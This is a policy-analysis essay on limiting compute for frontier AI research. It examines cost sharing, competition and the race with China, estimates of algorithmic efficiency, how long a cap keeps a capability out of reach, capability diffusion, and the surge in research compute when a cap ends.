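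Economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. In the model, a regulator reduces the risk of catastrophe but can take only a limited amount of service away from customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking safety compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%; a 25% chance falls to 14%. The best tested rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on how quickly additional compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well. They suggest that a regulator could get much of the benefit without slowing research, if compute for safety is what matters most.

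Checking compliance would reduce privacy. Auditors would handle sensitive business records and some customers' conversations, and devices that record network traffic could expose still more. AI auditors could help, since a company can delete their memory after an inspection, but customers would have to trust the AI as well as the company.

Any such rule also gives regulators power over a valuable industry. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed share is harder to abuse than a risk assessment, because it applies equally to every frontier company and an auditor can check it against records. An official who disliked a company could more easily hide bias in a judgment about risk. IFP lists misuse by regulators, including the concentration of power in a few companies, among the dangers any policy should avoid.

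Capping research at a fixed share of each company's compute tends to preserve the existing order among companies. Under a 15% cap, a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 for research, while one with 150,000 could use only 22,500. Exempting smaller companies would let the second developer use all its chips for research and match the first. That would help competition, but it would also let research move to companies outside the cap. A regulator would have to weigh both effects when choosing the size at which the rule applies, and stop large developers from splitting into companies small enough to be exempt.

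The most common objection to a domestic cap is that foreign developers would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by roughly four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because China would have less to copy and distill. On this estimate, a domestic rule could gain at most about a year.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If both countries used 66% of their compute for capabilities research and only the United States then adopted a 15% cap, its advantage in research compute would fall to about two to one (9 × 15 ÷ 66). If the initial gap were sixfold, as Rhodium estimates, the advantage would fall to about 1.4 to one. These ratios compare national totals,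 and Parrack considers the possibility of China combining its companies' chips while the United States did not. In that case, three American developers sharing a two-to-one advantage equally would each have only two thirds as much research compute as the combined Chinese project.

The United States could respond by lifting the cap, since the chips would still be in its data centers. This makes a limit on the research share safer to try than a limit on the number of chips, but it also makes the collapse of a long international agreement dangerous. After several years, developers could suddenly move a much larger stock of chips into research, and progress could become far faster than before the limit. The AI Futures Project's international plan therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing hardware if the agreement fails.

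## How long would a limit on compute last as algorithms improve?

A compute cap gets weaker every year even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. How long the cap keeps a capability out of reach depends on how far it is below the compute required today and how fast that requirement falls. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold.

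### How fast the need for compute falls

By the most familiar estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given accuracy at predicting text fell about threefold each year. Anson Ho and other researchers calculated this in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its 95% range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho, now writing for Epoch AI, concedes that this is false and that the true rate of improvement could be much slower.

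Other estimates try to cover all methods of saving training compute, including better data and post-training. Cunningham and colleagues list the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker as 3.5-fold, while Epoch AI lists it as threefold, with a range of 2 to 40. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. All these estimates rely mostly on data about pre-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards.

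Benchmark scores give a result in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, which shows how much capability additional compute buys. They credited the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better software:

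yearly efficiency gain = exp(yearly capability gain at fixed compute ÷ capability gain per unit of log compute) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The divisor is hard to measure, and small errors in it have large effects. The estimated gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 family and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1.

The highest estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, is for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each capability level, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. Averaged with subjective weights, the trends imply a 60-fold gain in efficiency each year. Trends based on so few models can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the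 training compute. Epoch AI points out that extending that pace for a year would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. The gap between the two models reflects differences between the companies more than a month of research progress.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments give estimates at the low end, found that the most valuable improvements save more compute in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise that work as showing a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later post on the same research, puts the gain at about 1.6-fold if the data and model size stay fixed. These figures leave out most of the benefit of better data.

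Some savings also depend on another model that someone has already trained with more compute. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The fast catch-up rates therefore apply best to a limit that leaves some developers free to train such larger models, and the slower rates to a limit that binds everybody.

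### Why prices fall even faster

The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it, by most estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

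This is a price, so it can fall for reasons unrelated to algorithmic efficiency. Chips improve, competition lowers developers' profits, and companies with patient investors may sell below cost. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it.

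*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that prices for a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It then looks only at open models, which any cloud company can offer, to reduce the effect of competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves about threefold a year for algorithms, according to the passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Removing the same factors from the newer 13-fold figure would leave roughly 4- to 8-fold.

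Even that remainder is different from training efficiency. A developer can train a smaller model on more text until it matches a larger one. The smaller model takes less compute to run, but may take more to train. A company with many users will accept this trade because it pays for training once and for running the model with every request.

Training efficiency determines when an automated laboratory can build a model good enough to do research, and running efficiency determines how many copies its chips can support. A cap could therefore keep a laboratory from training a better model while the number of AI researchers it can run grows severalfold a year. The compute needed to run the best AI researchers may fall more slowly, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that models often have to write much longer outputs to do newly solvable tasks, so the compute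 needed for a task falls fast only once the capability is no longer new.

How long a limit lasts also depends on the unit in which the law counts hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and connections, which help run agents but aren't captured by a count of operations. A laboratory that kept replacing its chips with newer ones of the same total arithmetic speed could run about 1.8 times as many agents each year (4.6 ÷ 2.6) without exceeding a cap in H100-equivalents or changing its software.

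### The life of a limit

Suppose a capability needs compute C today and the law allows each developer T. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, the need after t years is C ÷ g^t. The limit stops working when that equals T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies the formula to the estimates above.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Limit 10 times below present need | 100 times below | 1,000 times below |
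|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at small scale | 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| All methods, from a statistical model | 3.5 | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| Benchmark scores | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| All methods, Ho's best guess | 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
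| Catching up with others | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

How long a limit lasts depends more on the value chosen for g than on how strict the limit is. A limit only 10 times below present need lasts longer if g is 1.5 than a limit 1,000 times below it does if g is 3.5 or more. Each tenfold tightening adds the same number of years, about two if g is 3 and one if g is 10, but affects many more people.

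Nobody knows C for a fully automated laboratory either. None existed as of August 2026, by Anthropic's measure, and the first might need 100,000 H100-equivalents or 10 million. At g = 3, that range alone changes how long any given limit would last by 4.2 years. A government would have to set the cap before knowing C, and might learn it only when a laboratory became fully automated.

The formula also assumes that the law limits operations or their equivalent. If the law limited the number of chips instead, or if a small laboratory's budget were the real constraint, the limit would not last as long, because hardware improves too. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this means the limit would last 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

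### When the limit and automation change the pace

A limit on research compute slows the discovery of better algorithms, which makes the limit last longer, but automated research speeds that discovery up. A limit that would last 4.2 years with efficiency tripling every year would last 8.4 years if it halved the pace of progress, so that efficiency took two years to triple. If automation doubled the pace and the limit had no effect on it, the limit would last 2.1 years. If both effects occurred, they would cancel out and the limit would last 4.2 years.

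By the earlier estimates, a fivefold cut in compute slows human research by a factor of about 2 and fully automated research by a factor of 2.6 to 5. If automation had already doubled the pace of research, such a cut would extend how long the limit lasts from 2.1 years to between 5.5 and 10.5 years. This holds only if the limit restricts whoever makes the discoveries. A small country that capped only its own laboratories would hardly change g, because those laboratories could read about improvements made elsewhere.

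Holding research effort constant has a similar effect over time. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, if effort stops growing and φ is 0.75, Forethought's median value, the yearly gain falls from threefold to about 1.4-fold by the time efficiency has risen 100-fold. Getting there takes

(100^0.25 − 1) ÷ (0.25 × ln 3) ≈ 7.9 years

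instead of 4.2. This is a calculation for human researchers. AI researchers can keep multiplying on the same chips as they become more efficient, so total effort could keep growing under a fixed cap.

Part of the historical gain may also disappear if training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts models, each larger than the last. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer of the same size stays twofold throughout. The apparent progress comes entirely from using an old invention in larger runs. A strict worldwide cap on the size of training runs would stop this kind of progress, which is a reason to expect a rate closer to 1.5 than to 2.5 under such a cap.

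Automation may first affect the cost of running models. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had optimised the software that serves it to users. According to the Latent Space newsletter *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%*, the cost of GPT-5.4's level of performance fell 13-fold in four months. At the typical early rate of decline that Roodman and Bye found, it would have fallen about fourfold in that time. The newsletter credits the model's work on itself, but a single price comparison cannot separate the effect of that work from the effect of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

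Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with making serving software faster, and less with new model designs. This could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. If two steps each take half of a laboratory's compute and AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, total efficiency only doubles. The other step then limits progress until AI can improve that too. Some software can also improve only so far. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its top speed can at most double its speed on that chip.

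There may also be a limit to how far millions of AI researchers can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report arguing that progress may depend on how well a laboratory can split up research, coordinate the parts and combine the results. That would limit g even where AI does all the research.

Whether the pace is rising or falling makes an enormous difference to a limit 100 times below present need:

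- If the pace starts at threefold a year and doubles every year, the limit lasts 2.0 years. A far stricter limit, 125,000 times below present need, lasts only 3.1.
- If the pace starts at threefold but halves every two years, total efficiency never rises more than about 24-fold, and the limit lasts indefinitely.

A strict limit is therefore worth least in the case that worries its supporters most, unless it also prevents the acceleration.

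### The first automated laboratory and the hundredth

More efficient training affects both when developers reach a capability and which developers can reach it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that training a model to a given level costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The largest developers also get better models for their money, so they usually reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

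The table covers three hypothetical laboratories and a capability that takes 10 million H100-equivalents today. All three can use every algorithmic improvement, and their compute stays constant. The last two columns add a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents per laboratory.

| Laboratory's compute | No cap, g = 3 | No cap, g = 10 | Cap, g = 3 | Cap, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.1 years | 1 year | 6.3 years | 3 years |
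| 10,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

The performance effect matters most if the danger is the first fully automated laboratory. People who expect an intelligence explosion worry about that laboratory because it might soon be far ahead of everybody else. A cap on the largest developers directly delays it, by 4.2 years in this example at a threefold gain.

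If the danger comes from the hundredth laboratory to gain a capability, because any one careless or malicious operator could do great harm, the access effect matters most. The cap does little to limit this effect, since the hundredth laboratory may already use less compute than the cap allows. It would help only indirectly, by slowing the improvements at large laboratories that small ones learn from.

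The cap also removes most of the warning, because the laboratories all arrive together. Without it, the leader arrives 4.2 years before the laboratories with 10,000 chips, which gives governments time to study one automated laboratory before there are many. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to use their lead to test for dangerous capabilities, share what they find and build defenses against weaker models. A strict cap leaves much less time for this. But the lead would not always help. Even with an excellent protein model, a developer may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

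#### Do small developers catch up?

Whether large developers stay ahead depends partly on how one measures capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a small developer that spends a constant amount on training with a frontier developer that spends exponentially more. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor a each year for the small developer and by a larger factor b for the frontier. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, the small developer catches up in the long run when

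P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

The gap always closes if performance has a maximum, such as a score of 100%. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C, which is extremely slow.

The same two models can give both results. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model must get every step right, and the small developer's model always makes ten times as many errors as the leader's:

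| Errors per step (leader, small developer) | Leader's success rate | Small developer's success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1% | 90% | 37% | 54 points |
| 0.01%, 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 9 points |
| 0.001%, 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 1 point |

For this task, the small developer eventually becomes about as useful as the leader, but the leader can still complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Similarly, in chess, a phone can now beat the world champion, while the best programs, running on larger computers, continue to improve.

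Both measures are relevant to automated research. Being able to do the work of today's research engineers is a threshold, and small developers will eventually cross it if efficiency keeps rising. The speed of research has no obvious maximum, so a developer with more compute could remain ahead in a race. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for threshold capabilities, controls on compute only delay a restricted developer. The delay may still be long, because the gap typically widens before it narrows and leaders can make it harder for others to catch up by keeping improvements secret.

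### Lowering the limit every year

A regulator could try to keep a capability out of reach by lowering the limit as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two. The table shows when the cap would fall to the computing power of much smaller machines.

| The cap falls to | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
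|---|---|---|---|
| A server with eight H100s | 17.6 years | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| One H100 | 22.7 years | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |
| A gaming computer a tenth as fast as an H100 | 28.4 years | 10.5 years | 5.0 years |

Gaming computers also improve. If their speed grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the falling cap reaches the level of a gaming computer after about 8 years instead of 10.5.

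Enforcement would become impractical well before that. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so at most 2,000 owners could hold 10,000 or more, but as many as 2.5 million could hold eight. As the limit fell, a rule for a few large companies would come to cover universities, hospitals and small businesses, and then households. The exemption for small-scale computing that Sastry and colleagues recommend would have to end. Fogelson and colleagues say that controlling capabilities this widespread may require restrictions built into the hardware itself, which would take new technology and a great deal of political will.

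A regulator might not have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, while hardware following Moore's law would have improved 32-fold. If small machines gain so little from new algorithms, a limit could stay well above what those machines can do for decades. But the estimate leaves out post-training and most improvements in data, which may matter more for research agents than better pre-training does.

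Ordinary computers can already run good models that somebody else trained. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the frontier on several measures. A limit on training would not remove models that people have already downloaded. To keep automated researchers off small machines, a government would also have to stop developers from releasing capable models, which is a control on software.

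### Chips that accumulate under a limit

A limit on research may not stop companies from buying chips to serve customers. If the limit ends, they can move those chips into research within days. How much research compute jumps depends on the kind of limit. The table starts from Larsen and Dean's example, in which a cap cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 15%. It assumes that the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that the research share returns to 66% as soon as the cap ends.

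| Kind of limit | Jump in research compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of total compute | 4.4 times | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |
| A fixed amount of compute | 11 times | 77 times | 520 times |
| An amount lowered threefold each year | 34 times | 2,100 times | 127,000 times |

Lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms therefore makes the jump in the pace of research far larger when the limit ends. The formulas used earlier for fully automated research imply that 77 times as much compute would speed up progress by a factor of 14 to 77, so work that took a year under the limit would take between five days and four weeks. Those formulas are based on much smaller changes, and in practice large training runs and the difficulty of dividing up the work would slow the research down.

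Released models could also improve suddenly when the limit ends. If it had kept training runs at a fixed size for three years, a developer could then train the next model with 17.6 times as much compute, assuming training uses the same share of total compute as before. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, that adds about 19 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

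One reply is that developers would have used these chips for research anyway. Ending the limit gives them the compute they would have had without it, but their algorithms are still behind. On this view, the limit has gained time even if progress is very fast afterwards. The reply is reasonable about when a dangerous capability arrives. But the limit may also have compressed several years of gradual change into a few months, leaving less time to test each model before the next one. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on what people do with the years they gain.

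A planned end to the limit could be gradual. If regulators let research compute double every six months, a 77-fold increase would take about three years. That doesn't help if a government withdraws from an agreement overnight or a company decides to ignore the law. Restricting chip production would prevent the stock of chips from building up, so a developer leaving such an agreement would have to wait for factories to make more. The restriction would also leave fewer chips for everyone who uses AI for something other than research.
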